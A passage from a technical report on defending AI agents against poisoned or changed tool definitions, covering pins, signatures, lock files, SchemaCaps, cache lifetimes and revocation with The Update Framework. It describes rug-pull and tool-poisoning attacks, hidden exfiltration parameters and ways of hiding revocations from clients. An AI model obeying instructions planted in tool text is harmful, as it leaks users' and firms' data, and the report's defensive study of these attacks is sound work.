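A client that pinned the artifact digest of the reviewed release would have refused these updates, because each one contained new code and so had a new digest. But a firm that wants updates has to review them, which the study suggests is hard. After the researchers disguised the code, a static scan flagged only one of the 52 malicious releases. A short trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28. A reviewer who relied on such tools would have approved many of the releases that the pin had delayed.

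### Putting the hash on a public ledger

A hostile publisher can sign two definitions, then send one to a reviewer and the other to everyone else. A public record of the current definition makes this easier to detect.

*ERC-8257* (Sears and Ghods, 2026) proposes such a record for Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. A tool's creator publishes a manifest containing the tool's name, description, web address and schemas. The ledger stores the manifest's location and hash. A client fetches the manifest, computes its hash and compares it with the one on the ledger. If a server sends one client a different manifest, that client will find that the hashes don't match. The ledger also publicly records every change to the stored hash.

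The proposal uses the canonical form from RFC 8785 and adds rules for text. A client must reject a manifest whose characters aren't in a standard Unicode form rather than silently convert them. This is safer than the normalisation that hid a harmful change in jkelly-dev1's experiment.

Anyone can register a tool, according to OpenSea's developer guide *Agent tool registry (ERC-8257)*. Only the tool's creator can replace its hash, but they can do so at any time and without a review. The record therefore works much like a signature, because it shows which account issued the content. A client that accepts whatever hash is currently on the ledger will also accept a poisoned update. To get the protection of a pin, a firm has to store the hash it reviewed and refuse later ones.

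ERC-8257 is marked as a draft, and QuickNode (2026), a company that sells blockchain services, also described it as one on 22 June, two months after its authors proposed it. ERC-8257 is an Ethereum proposal and not part of MCP, so an MCP client wouldn't check the ledger unless a developer added that step.

### Pins, signatures or both

The table shows what happens to the definition in each of the four situations. It assumes that the firm stores each pin under the server's configured address.

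| Situation | Pin only | Signature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher issues a good update | Blocked until someone reviews it | Accepted at once | Blocked until review, and the reviewer can check who issued it |
| The publisher turns hostile and signs poisoned text | Blocked | Accepted | Blocked |
| A thief with the key delivers poisoned text | Blocked | Accepted | Blocked, though the valid signature may reassure the reviewer |
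| An impostor copies the tool | Blocked, because its server has no pin | An edited copy is blocked. An exact copy is accepted unless the signed text names the server | Blocked, and a failed signature warns a reviewer who is asked to approve it |

The last column shows the same definitions blocked as the first. Once a reviewer approves a signed text, any other text fails the pin check, signed or not. Pins are therefore the better choice for a firm that can have only one of the two, if it can keep up with the reviews.

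A signature is useful when a person has to make a decision. At the first approval, there is no earlier definition to compare with, but a signature from a known key is some evidence that the tool isn't from an impostor. After a hash mismatch, a signature helps the firm decide how urgently to respond. A changed definition with a valid signature is probably an ordinary update and can wait for a routine review. If a publisher that always signs its definitions sends an unsigned one, someone may have broken into its server, and the firm should stop using all of that server's tools until it knows more.

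## Updates: which changes need a new review

A pinned registry blocks a changed tool until somebody approves the new definition. Premise 6, that this burden is worth bearing, depends partly on how many changes there are and how many of them a person has to read.

### From a mismatch to a new pin

Suppose the bookkeeping server starts to send a definition of `find_invoice` with the extra parameter `send_copy_to`. A careful firm would handle the change like this:

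1. **Detect the mismatch.** The gateway hashes the new definition and finds that it differs from the pin.
2. **Hold the new definition.** The gateway saves the full text for a reviewer and blocks the tool, including any calls that the model wrote earlier and that are still waiting for someone's approval.
3. **Show the difference field by field.** The reviewer sees that the description is the same and that the input schema has a new optional parameter. If one release changes ten tools, the reviewer should see all ten together, because one explanation often covers them.
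4. **Decide.** The reviewer can approve the change, refuse it, or approve it with a restriction, such as blocking any call that fills in `send_copy_to`.
5. **Store the new hash** with the reviewer's name, the date, the reason and the hash it replaces.
6. **Roll out in stages.** A few agents get the new definition first, and the rest follow if nothing breaks.
7. **Keep a way back.** The registry keeps the old definition and, for a server the firm runs itself, the old package.

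In step 5, the reviewer should check that the stored hash matches the text they read in the comparison. The tool mcpseal has a command that trusts a tool's current definition, and a server could send new text after the reviewer reads the comparison but before they run a command like this.

Staged rollouts can themselves cause errors. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of GitHub's server behind one address. Whenever a call written from the newer definition to request a private repository reached an older copy, it requested a public one instead. The mismatch disappeared when they sent all of each client's calls to the same copy. A firm should therefore move whole agents to the new version rather than a percentage of calls.

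Rolling back an update carries the same danger. In another test, Kim and Kang replaced every copy with the older version while calls were waiting, and all the waiting calls then requested public repositories. Before rolling back, a firm should finish or discard waiting calls and check that the old version doesn't contain a flaw that the update fixed. A firm may be unable to roll back a remote server, because restoring the old text in the registry doesn't restore the operator's old software.

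### Lock files in code review

Programmers have long had a similar problem with software packages, which they usually handle with a lock file. According to Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool*, a well-designed lock file records the exact version of each package and a hash of its contents. Developers keep the file with the project's code, so changes to it go through the same review as changes to the code.

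DataStax's *MCP trust (toolprint)* describes a lock file for tool definitions. The toolprint program lists what a server offers, hashes each definition and saves the hashes in `toolprint.lock`. When a developer proposes a change to the project, an automated check compares the live definitions with the file and fails if they differ. If the difference was intended, the developer runs a command that writes the new hashes, then submits the updated file so a reviewer can see which definitions changed. DataStax also runs the check weekly, because an outside server can change without any change to the project.

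Some lock files have extra protection against tampering. mcp-warden signs its file, so an attacker would need the key to forge the signature. mcp-lock's *mcp lock* describes a lock file for server packages that contains a checksum of the whole file. The checksum reveals a careless manual edit, but an attacker who can edit the file can also recompute the checksum.

With a weekly check, agents may still read a changed definition for up to a week. The lock file is a good record of what people approved, but the client or gateway has to enforce the same hashes whenever it receives a tool list.

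The tool lock file also needs a human reviewer. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that other software automatically merged about 8% of the pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's program for proposing package updates. If a firm merged changes to its tool lock file this way, a poisoned definition would get a valid pin without anyone reading it.

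### Changes without a new version number

A security team can't treat every mismatch as an emergency. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends sorting mismatches by the server's version number. Changes that come with a higher version number go into an ordinary queue for re-approval. If a description changes without a higher version number, the system should alert someone at once.

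A release is an expected event, and publishers often reword descriptions when they issue one. A change without a release happened outside that process. Somebody may have edited the live server, or an intruder may have broken into it. The change may also be harmless, as when a database server adds a tool whenever someone adds a table.

Reviewers should use the version number only to decide how quickly to look at a change. A hostile publisher can raise the number as easily as an honest one, so a changed tool has to stay blocked until someone reviews it, whether or not the number went up.

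The method also works badly for some remote services. Google Cloud says it may add, change or remove tools on its remote MCP servers, including their names, parameters and descriptions, at any time without warning. An urgent alert for each unannounced change would soon become a nuisance. Google Cloud advises customers who need fixed names to build their own server on its versioned interfaces, which is also the best choice for a firm that wants dependable pins.

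Even accurate version numbers give little information about individual tools. Lane (2026), in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You*, examined all 20,359 servers then in the public registry and found that 96.9% of their version strings followed the standard format. But each version number applies to a whole server, and the protocol has no version number for a single tool. Lane also points out that the usual checks for breaking changes cover a tool's structure and miss a rewritten description. He recommends giving users the same notice for a new description as for a new schema.

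trackr.live warns that servers under development produce constant mismatches, and calls them the most common reason why teams switch the alert off. It gives no figures for this, but the advice to keep those servers out of the alert system is sensible.

### How often entries and definitions change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) has the best measurements over time. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry, covering 19,099 servers over 88.6 days from April to July 2026. For each server, Bharti compared hashes of the whole registry record and of the description alone.

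Each of these descriptions summarizes a whole server in at most 100 characters. Agents receive separate tool definitions, and an operator can rewrite all of them without changing the server's registry entry. The figures are therefore only a rough guide to the work of maintaining pins.

| Time since first snapshot | Records that had changed | Descriptions that had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
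| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figures are the most reliable, because few servers had been in the registry long enough to count toward the 89-day ones. By those 30-day figures, a firm with 200 typical servers would see about 24 changed records and 7 changed descriptions in a month, which one person could easily review.

The same servers keep changing, so a firm that budgeted from the daily rate would greatly overestimate its review work. In Bharti's data, 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, and three-quarters never changed. About 1.5% of records changed on a typical day. If each day's changes hit a random set of servers, 36% of records, or 72 of the firm's 200, would change within a month, which is much higher than the real figure.

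Re-auditing only the servers that have changed most in the past would miss most later description changes. Bharti ranked servers by their earlier changes and found that the top 5% included only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. That is about four times better than chance, but few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by. The ranking also can't include new servers, which accounted for about half of the later description changes.

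Comparing hashes requires no prediction. A program can check every entry and send a reviewer only those that have changed. Across the whole registry, reviewers would have had about 39 new descriptions to read per day, compared with 2,700 for a complete weekly re-audit.

New servers changed most often. Among servers that Bharti could follow from their first week to their tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days. A firm that waits a couple of months before approving a new server could therefore avoid some repeat reviews.

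Bharti also examined the results of a scanner that judges registry descriptions. Of its 18,543 live verdicts, 747 (4.03%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. About half of these were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Only 13 of the 747 had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates are a poor substitute for comparing hashes. The scanner is Bharti's own, and outsiders can't check these counts because the verdicts are not public.

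Tool definitions may change much more often than registry entries. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 9,273 versions of 515 server packages for *MCPEvol-Bench*, a test of how agents cope with changing tools. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The most common changes were editing tool descriptions and adding new tools.

The review load depends heavily on which servers a firm chooses. Ameur and colleagues counted 2,004 new approvals for whole-definition pins over 21 months. Only 109 came from official reference servers, and the other 1,895 came from popular third-party packages. Judging by the release counts, there were 13 of these packages, which averages about 146 approvals each. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers sampled at most 20 releases per package.

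The work is more manageable if reviewers handle each update as a unit. The 1,895 approvals came from at most 228 updates, so an update changed eight or more tools on average. One server added the same two parameters to 37 tools, which a reviewer could understand as a single change.

Nobody in these studies timed a review. If each changed definition took five minutes, 2,004 of them would take 167 hours, or about eight hours a month for 39 packages. A firm with hundreds of agents could spend that much time, since one review covers them all, but a single developer probably couldn't. The packages also gained 907 new tools, but these can stay off the allowlist until somebody needs them.

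### SchemaCaps: reviewing only wider authority

Some changes to a tool, such as removing one of its options, don't let an agent do anything new. Ameur and colleagues propose a rule called SchemaCaps, which accepts such changes automatically and requires human review only when a change might widen the agent's authority.

Their main example is Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a `shell` parameter, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But a firm's rules about permitted commands might be written for one shell and fail to restrict another.

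An argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses or how the action runs. A page number or search filter usually doesn't carry authority. By default, SchemaCaps treats every argument as carrying authority, so a hostile server can't avoid a review by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

To state the rule exactly, let $S$ be the approved input schema, $S'$ the new one and $K$ the set of arguments that carry authority. Let $\pi_K[S]$ be all the combinations of values that those arguments can take in calls that $S$ accepts. The change doesn't widen authority if

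$$\pi_K[S'] \subseteq \pi_K[S]$$

The new schema must not permit any combination of argument values that the old one ruled out. If a call omits an argument, the rule uses the schema's default or, if there is none, a special value meaning that the server decides.

The table shows the main kinds of widening that Ameur and colleagues found among 580 compatible schema changes. One change can appear in several rows.

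| Change to the schema | Number of changes |
|---|---|
| A new argument where the tool previously rejected undeclared ones | 167 |
| An argument accepts a wider range of values | 134 |
| The tool begins to accept undeclared arguments | 129 |
| A required argument becomes optional | 45 |
| An argument can now be null, an explicit empty value | 21 |
| A default value changes | 1 |

When a new definition arrives, the algorithm runs through these checks:

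1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the firm has relabelled one of the tool's arguments as harmless since the approval, suspend the tool.
3. If a behaviour hint has become more permissive, for example because the server no longer marks the tool as read-only, suspend the tool.
4. If the input schema is the same, accept the definition.
5. If the schema links arguments in a way that prevents checking them separately, or contains a reference that the client can't resolve, suspend the tool.
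6. Look for the kinds of widening in the table, and for a few rarer ones, such as the removal of an argument that used to be required. Suspend the tool if there are any.
7. For each argument, test whether the old schema accepted every value that the new one accepts. Suspend the tool if the answer is no or unclear.
8. Otherwise, accept the new schema, store its hash and add a signed entry to a log.

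Step 5 is necessary because some widenings are visible only when arguments are checked together. Suppose a schema requires either an ID or a path, so each can be absent if the other is present. If a new version lets a call omit both, checking each argument separately finds no difference.

SchemaCaps would have required 645 new approvals over the 21 months, compared with 1,197 for pinning the input schemas. A rule that checks only compatibility would have required 617, but it would have accepted 412 compatible changes that widened something. SchemaCaps catches all 412 with only 28 more reviews.

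Most of the 412 changes were probably harmless, but the researchers judged the arguments by hand and found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with real authority. The most worrying changes were concentrated in a few servers, so the pilot shows that such widening happens but not how common it is in general.

The checks are fairly convincing. Ameur and colleagues generated 600 artificial changes, small enough to determine exactly whether each one widened authority, and 330 did. An earlier version of the algorithm accepted 27 of those 330 without review. The corrected version accepted none, though it still suspended the tool for 123 of the 270 harmless changes. A typical decision took 22 milliseconds, and the slowest took about ten seconds.

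### What SchemaCaps accepts without review

SchemaCaps requires fewer reviews but leaves a large security gap, because it ignores changes to a tool's description or title, which made up 807 of the 2,004 changes. Ameur and colleagues state that they don't address malicious instructions in descriptions. The WhatsApp rug pull, which changed only a description, would have passed at step 4.

Parameter descriptions appear to have the same problem. They are part of the input schema, but rewriting one doesn't change which values the schema accepts, so adding an instruction to the model there wouldn't count as widening.

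Surprisingly, SchemaCaps would also accept the new `send_copy_to` parameter in `find_invoice` under this rule. The approved schema doesn't forbid undeclared arguments, and JSON Schema permits them by default. Formally, an agent could always have sent a `send_copy_to` value, so declaring the parameter widens nothing. In practice, though, the declaration makes the parameter visible to the model. A firm can prevent this by making its client reject undeclared arguments from the first approval onwards, because any new argument would then count as widening.

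SchemaCaps also accepts changes that make a tool stricter, even if they break old calls. For example, a new required argument may stop an agent from finishing its work, but it gives the agent no extra authority. SchemaCaps accepts changes to the format of results too, as well as new code behind the same definition, which a pin wouldn't catch either.

A firm could use SchemaCaps for schemas and have a person read every changed description. In the pilot, this would have required at least about 1,450 reviews, 645 for widened authority and 807 for new descriptions or titles. Some of the roughly 550 schema changes that SchemaCaps accepts probably also came with new descriptions, which would raise the total. The combination would therefore avoid at most about a quarter of the reviews that full pinning needs.

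That is a modest saving for fairly complicated software. SchemaCaps is more useful for prioritizing reviews. Reviewers could deal first with changes that widen authority and read the others when they have time.

### How existing clients treat a changed tool

Ameur and colleagues' survey found no client that asks for a new approval when a tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs. Their test server had a tool called `read_file`. Mid-session, the server lifted a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a `webhookUrl` parameter, which could be used to send data to an outside address. The server announced the change but kept the tool's name and description the same. The researchers then had each client fetch the new tool list and send a call that only the new schema allowed.

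The strength of the evidence varies by product:

| Product | Evidence | Treatment of the changed tool |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript kit | Tested, code read | Sent the new call without a fresh approval |
| MCP's Python kit | Tested, code read | Sent the new call without a fresh approval |
| Vercel's AI SDK | Tested, code read | No warning by default. An optional check reports any change |
| Invariant Labs' scanner, version 0.4.2 | Tested, code read | No warning, because only the schema had changed |
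| VS Code | Code read | The old approval still applies |
| Claude Code | Documentation | Fetches the new list and matches permissions by tool name |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Documentation | Unknown. Its allowlist matches names |

The results for the two software kits are solid, but a developer who builds an application with a kit can add a check. The entry for Claude Code is weaker because it relies on documentation, and the product may behave differently. A firm shouldn't assume that its client will ask again after a change. It can run a similar test to find out.

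Web browsers already handle updates better. Ameur and colleagues note that if an update to an extension requires a new permission, browsers disable the extension until the user accepts the permission. The decision is easier for browsers because they compare a fixed list of permissions, while tool definitions contain free text and arbitrary schemas.

### Four rules for sorting changes

A firm can review every change, review only those that widen authority, approve changes automatically after a delay, or trust the publisher.

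| Rule | New approvals in the 21-month pilot | What can get through unread |
|---|---|---|
| Review every change | 2,004 | Nothing in the definition |
| Review only widening | 645 | A poisoned description |
| Approve after a delay | None, unless someone raises an alarm | Any attack that nobody reports in time |
| Trust the publisher | None | Anything sent by the publisher or by someone using its account |

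The delay has the best evidence, though all of it concerns software packages. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, found that the malicious releases it examined stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and that a seven-day delay would have kept out 40 of 41. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports a similar finding by William Woodruff that eight of the ten supply-chain attacks he examined had a window of less than a week.

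Seven days is also the most common choice. In Tanaka and colleagues' study of popular projects that had added a delay to Dependabot, 64.3% of the configurations with a general delay set it to seven days. Many of these projects were following a warning from an automated code checker, so this popularity doesn't show that seven days is the best length.

A seven-day delay would have been slightly too short for postmark-mcp, because the public warning came eight days after the malicious version was released. A delay can also hold back urgent security fixes, so the firm needs a way to approve them early.

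Delaying an update gives security companies time to scan the new version. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that delays work only because other people install the new version first and suffer the consequences. This is partly right, but the scans don't depend on victims, so the companies would still have a week to find the problem if everyone waited seven days.

The objection is much stronger for tool definitions on remote servers. There may be no public copy to scan, and a hostile server can send poisoned text to one customer and clean text to everyone else. If nobody else sees the poisoned text, waiting a week achieves nothing. The firm could keep using the old version of a package during the delay, but it can't do that with a remote tool because the operator has already replaced the old version.

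Trusting the publisher is the easiest rule to apply and the weakest. *A Difference Without a Distinction* tested a pin on the publisher's identity against 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher the researchers had identified, sometimes by inference. The pin let all 21 through because the attackers had used the accounts of earlier publishers.

For packages that a firm runs itself, it is most practical to keep using the approved version for a week after a new release and then review the changes. The delay filters out many bad releases before anyone spends time reviewing them, and agents keep working in the meantime. When a tool on a remote server changes, it has to stay blocked until someone has read the new definition, so the firm needs a reviewer who can respond within hours or a task that can wait. In both cases, a change can safely skip human review only if it leaves all the text the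 same and makes the schema stricter.

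## Revocation: withdrawing a tool and how soon that takes effect

A changed definition causes a hash mismatch, but a tool that turns out to be dangerous without changing still matches its pin, so clients keep using it. To stop the tool, someone has to revoke it by withdrawing its approval, and the revocation has to reach every client.

Pinning can leave a known flaw in use. If a firm pins the artifact digest of a server package and the publisher then fixes a security hole, the firm's machines keep running the flawed version until someone approves the new one.

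It is safer for the registry to keep a revoked tool's hash, mark it as revoked and record the reason than to delete the pin. Clients then have to refuse the definition even though the hash matches. If the registry deleted the pin, a reviewer might later find the same definition in the queue, see nothing wrong with it and approve it again.

### What a withdrawal has to reach

A firm may need to withdraw more than one tool at a time:

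| What the firm withdraws | Typical reason | What the withdrawal has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| One definition | A reviewer missed an instruction in the text | The same text on any other server, and conversations that already contain it |
| One package version | A backdoor or security flaw | Running copies, installed copies and older versions with the same flaw |
| A server | The operator turned hostile or lost the domain | All its tools and prompts, and any credentials it holds |
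| A publisher's key | Theft | Every approval for which the signature was part of the evidence |
| A reviewer's approvals | Somebody took over the reviewer's account | Every pin under that reviewer's name, until someone else has read the definitions |

The last two are only possible if the registry recorded who signed and who approved each definition.

Removing a tool from the allowlist doesn't remove its definition from a model's context. An agent's conversation can last for hours, and the model may keep writing calls to the revoked tool. A gateway can refuse these calls fairly easily, because Model Context Protocol now requires HTTP requests to carry the tool's name in a header, which the gateway can read without parsing the whole message. If the definition itself is poisoned, the firm also has to end the conversation, because the text can steer the agent's use of other tools even when calls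 to the revoked one are blocked.

A local server is usually a process that the host starts once and keeps running for the whole session, as Aun and colleagues point out, so revoking it includes stopping that process. Calls waiting for a person's approval need a fresh check before they run. Long-running jobs also need attention because, under the July revision, a client polls the server for a job's state, and the server may keep working even if the client stops polling.

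Credentials are easy to forget when withdrawing a tool. If the bookkeeping server holds a token that gives access to the firm's invoices, its operator can keep using the token after the last agent has disconnected. The firm has to cancel the token with the service that issued it.

### How long a client may keep a tool list

A tool list that a client fetched an hour ago may no longer match what the server offers. McCaffrey (2026), in *TTL for List Results*, proposed the two fields that the July revision uses to manage this. `ttlMs` sets how many milliseconds the client should treat the list as fresh, and `cacheScope` determines who may keep a copy. If `cacheScope` is "public", a gateway may store one copy and give it to every user. If it is "private", only the requesting user's client may keep the list.

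Suppose the bookkeeping server sends a list with a `ttlMs` of 300,000, or five minutes. A client that needs the list two minutes later uses its copy, but if it needs the list after six minutes, it asks the server again. The client shouldn't fetch a new list in the background every five minutes, so an idle agent may hold an old one for much longer. The server can cancel the remaining time by sending a notice that its list has changed, but a hostile server won't send one.

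McCaffrey considers the danger of an overlong lifetime "minimal" because `ttlMs` is a hint that clients can ignore. This is true of clients that ignore it. jkelly-dev1 tested a client that obeys it.

In the test, a server first sent a list with the tool's original definition, then sent a changed definition in every later list. Each list had a lifetime of 300 seconds. The client reached a point where it would have called the tool twelve times, at 30-second intervals. jkelly-dev1 counted a call as exposed if it would have come after the server changed the tool but before the client noticed.

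| Client's rule | Lists requested | Calls exposed | Calls refused | Time until detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the server's lifetime | 2 | 9 | 2 | 300 seconds |
| Keep lists for 60 seconds at most | 6 | 1 | 10 | 60 seconds |
| Request the list before every call | 12 | 0 | 11 | 30 seconds |

The list requests were real, but the clock and the tool calls were simulated. The results follow from the timing. If an agent makes a call every $g$ seconds and keeps a list for $L$ seconds, a server that changes immediately after the first listing receives $L/g - 1$ exposed calls. The software kit that jkelly-dev1 used caps a list's lifetime at 24 hours, which would allow 2,879 exposed calls at the same pace of one call every 30 seconds.

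An exposed call is less dangerous if the attack depends on a poisoned description, because the model still reads the old, approved text during the cache period and the new instructions can't reach it. But the agent is still sending data to a server whose behaviour has probably changed along with the definition.

A firm should set its own cap instead of accepting the server's number. In this test, a sixty-second cap removed eight of the nine exposed calls and added four requests. Checking before every call makes sense for a tool that moves money, but each check adds a round trip, and a server with hundreds of tools has to send a long list.

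A firm revokes a tool by changing its own allowlist, but clients keep copies of the allowlist as well as the tool list. A client with a fresh tool list and a day-old allowlist will still accept a tool that the firm revoked this morning.

### Adding up the delay

The longest time for which a dangerous tool can stay in use is the sum of five delays:

$$T_{\max} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{publish}} + T_{\text{cache}} + T_{\text{session}}$$

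Detection lasts from when the tool becomes harmful until the firm finds out. Then somebody has to decide to revoke the tool, and the decision has to reach the copy of the registry that clients read. The cache time is the longest a client may keep its old allowlist. The session time is the longest an agent may run without rechecking the allowlist.

Suppose `find_invoice` starts copying invoices to a stranger while its definition stays the same. As with postmark-mcp, the public warning comes eight days later. The security team needs four hours to confirm the problem, and the copies of the registry update once an hour. In the first setup below, clients fetch the allowlist once a day and check it only at the start of a session, which can last up to eight hours. In the second, a gateway reads the registry directly every five minutes and checks every call.

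| Delay | Daily fetch, check at session start | Gateway checks every call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 days | 8 days |
| Decision | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Publication | 1 hour | Almost none |
| Cache | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Session | 8 hours | None |
| **Total** | **9 days 13 hours** | **8 days 4 hours** |
| **After the warning** | **37 hours** | **about 4 hours** |

The faster setup shortens the total time by only a seventh, because most of that time is spent on detection. But it cuts the time after the warning from a day and a half to an afternoon. That period matters more than its length suggests, because other attackers also learn about the flaw from a public warning, and an operator who has been found out may take whatever they can still access.

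These delays are worst cases. If the warning arrives at a random moment in a client's daily cycle, the client fetches the new list twelve hours later on average. But a call waiting in a queue can outlast all five delays if nobody checks it again before it runs.

### Replayed and withheld lists

An attacker may try to lengthen these delays. Even if the registry signs its allowlist to prevent forgery, an attacker who controls a mirror or the network can send a client an old list with a valid signature. In a rollback attack, the list is older than one the client has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the list the client already has, so the client never learns about later revocations.

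The standard defence comes from software updates. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) after several Linux distributions ran into this problem (*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, 2010). In August 2008, an attacker broke into a system at Red Hat and used it to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Red Hat believed the key was safe but had no secure way to make users' computers reject the malicious packages already signed. Fedora, whose signing server was also broken into that month, had to replace its key by sending out a package signed with the old, possibly stolen one.

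TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys. A tool registry could use the same design, with approved definitions in place of software packages:

| Role | What its key signs | Use in a tool registry | Suggested lifetime of the signed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for all roles | Replacing a stolen key | Up to several years |
| Targets | The names and hashes of approved files | The allowlist and its pins | About the time until the next additions |
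| Snapshot | The current version of every list | Keeping several lists consistent | Slightly longer than the time between changes to the lists |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot | Confirming that nothing newer exists | A day or two, or less |

The lifetimes are adapted from Samuel and colleagues' advice. (They call the snapshot role "release".) Every signed file has a version number and an expiry date. According to the specification of The Update Framework, a client checks for updates roughly as follows:

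1. It looks for newer root files and reads them in order. A new root file needs enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature. It rejects the file if the version number is lower than the last one it saw, or if the file has expired.
3. It downloads the snapshot, whose hash has to match the timestamp file. No list may have a lower version number than before, and no list may have disappeared.
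4. It downloads the approved list and checks its version, signature and expiry date.
5. It downloads the file it wants and compares its hash with the one on the list.

Suppose version 41 of the allowlist contains `find_invoice` and version 42 leaves it out. A client that has seen version 42 will reject version 41, even if its signature is valid. If an attacker withholds version 42 from a client that has only seen version 41, the client will notice within a day or two, when its timestamp file expires, because the attacker can't sign a new one. Without that expiry, the attack might go unnoticed for months.

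The version numbers apply to the lists, not to the tools. To go back to an older definition, a firm issues version 43 of the list with the old hash on it. ETDI compares the version numbers of individual tools and leaves the handling of older versions to a policy.

### When the registry's own keys are stolen

TUF also limits the damage from stolen keys. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because software uses it constantly and has to keep it on a connected machine. A thief with only this key can't approve a tool, but can hide a revocation by confirming an old snapshot as current until another file expires. A thief who also has the snapshot key can hide the revocation until the approved list or the root file expires.

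This is a good reason not to give the allowlist a long lifetime. If the firm set it to expire after six months, a thief with those two keys could keep a revoked tool in use for almost that long.

To approve a malicious tool, a thief would need enough keys for the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles, or enough root keys to replace them all. Samuel and colleagues recommend that the root and targets roles require at least two signatures from separately stored keys. In a tool registry, two reviewers could hold the targets keys, which would also prevent a careless or dishonest reviewer from approving a tool alone.

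A thief can also sign a file with a very large version number, so genuine later files look out of date. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. When the root role replaces a stolen timestamp or snapshot key, clients delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files, so they accept normal version numbers again.

The client checks expiry dates against its own clock. An attacker who can set that clock back can make an expired file look valid, so the client needs a trustworthy time source.

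*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the frequent re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and describes the threat it addresses as fairly narrow. The objection has some force for a firm with one internal registry that clients reach over an encrypted connection, because an attacker would have to break into the registry or the connection to send old lists. Such a firm could manage with a single signed list that has a version number and expires after a day. A public registry with many mirrors has more reason to use the full TUF design.

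The size of the snapshot file is unlikely to be an obstacle. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for Python's package index, which then had over 8,000 libraries, and its snapshot file was about 460 KB compressed. The existing installer already downloaded nearly that much each time it ran.

TUF makes sure that clients receive the firm's current decisions, but it can't improve those decisions. The leaking releases that Aun and colleagues wrote would have passed every check listed above until someone removed them from the allowlist.

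### The lesson of web certificates

Websites have had the same problem for decades. If someone steals the private key for a site's certificate, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it. Browsers can find out by checking a published list of revoked certificates or by asking the authority's server about that certificate through a protocol called OCSP.

Browsers have often loaded a page when the certificate authority's server didn't answer a revocation check, because refusing would have made large parts of the web unusable whenever such a server broke down. But an attacker with a stolen key usually has to intercept the victim's traffic to impersonate a site, and can then also block the check, so it works mainly when there is no attack.

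Samuel and colleagues note that a rogue authority's certificate can be hard to revoke because many clients look inside the certificate itself to find out where to check its status. A client checking whether a tool is still approved should likewise get the registry's address from the firm's own configuration, not from the tool's server.

Short-lived certificates avoid much of this trouble because they stop working unless the authority renews them. Samuel and colleagues call this implicit revocation. An approval can expire even if an attacker blocks messages to the client, whereas explicit revocation requires a message to get through.

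A tool registry can issue approvals that expire and automatically renew those it has not revoked, with no new human review. If each approval lasts for time $A$ and the registry renews it every $r$, a client in regular contact always has at least $A - r$ left and can keep working through an outage of that length. An attacker who cuts the client off can keep a revoked tool in use for at most $A$. With 24-hour approvals renewed hourly, agents can work through a 23-hour outage, and a blocked revocation takes effect within a day.

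In revocation, expiry dates limit how long a client can act without contact from the registry. This use is separate from finding out-of-date scanner verdicts, which expiry dates did poorly in Bharti's data.

### Failing open or closed

A client that can't reach the registry may fail open (keep using the tools it has) or fail closed (refuse to use them). Failing open gives an attacker a reason to block the registry. If clients fail closed, one broken registry can stop every agent in the firm, and an attacker can cause that outage deliberately.

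The lifetime of an approval allows something in between, since a client can fail open until the approval expires and closed afterwards. A firm can set it according to the harm a tool could do:

| Type of tool | Reasonable lifetime without contact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up public information, such as the weather | A few days | The tool sees little private data, though its answers can still contain instructions |
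| Reads private records, such as `find_invoice` | A day | A longer outage is rare, and a hostile operator could copy a great deal in a week |
| Sends data out, pays, deletes or runs commands | A few minutes | A single call can do permanent harm |
| Needed in an emergency, such as a tool that shuts down a faulty machine | A week, if a person confirms each call | Refusing the call could do more harm than the tool |
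| Not yet approved | None | The client has no approval to extend |

These periods are rough starting points and assume that each tool works alone. An agent that can read invoices and fetch any web page can send the invoices out through the web tool, so if one agent has both tools, a firm should give both the shorter of the two lifetimes.

A client that fails open should also raise an alarm. If it silently keeps using old approvals, the security team won't know that revocation has stopped working. The Update Framework states that an attacker on the network can always block updates, but it requires the client to detect when it can't get them.

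MCP's own rule for failing open, from McCaffrey's proposal, lets a client use an expired tool list if fetching a new one returns an error. This is sensible when an honest server has a brief fault. But a hostile server could return an error to every `tools/list` request and still answer calls, which would keep the client on the old list while the tool behaves differently. A client that checks pins should therefore stop using a server that fails to list its tools for longer than the client's own cap.

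### How public registries remove servers

The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry removes little. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* lists illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work as grounds for removal. The registry won't remove a server for having a security vulnerability, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". When moderators remove a server, they set its status to "deleted" but usually leave the record readable.

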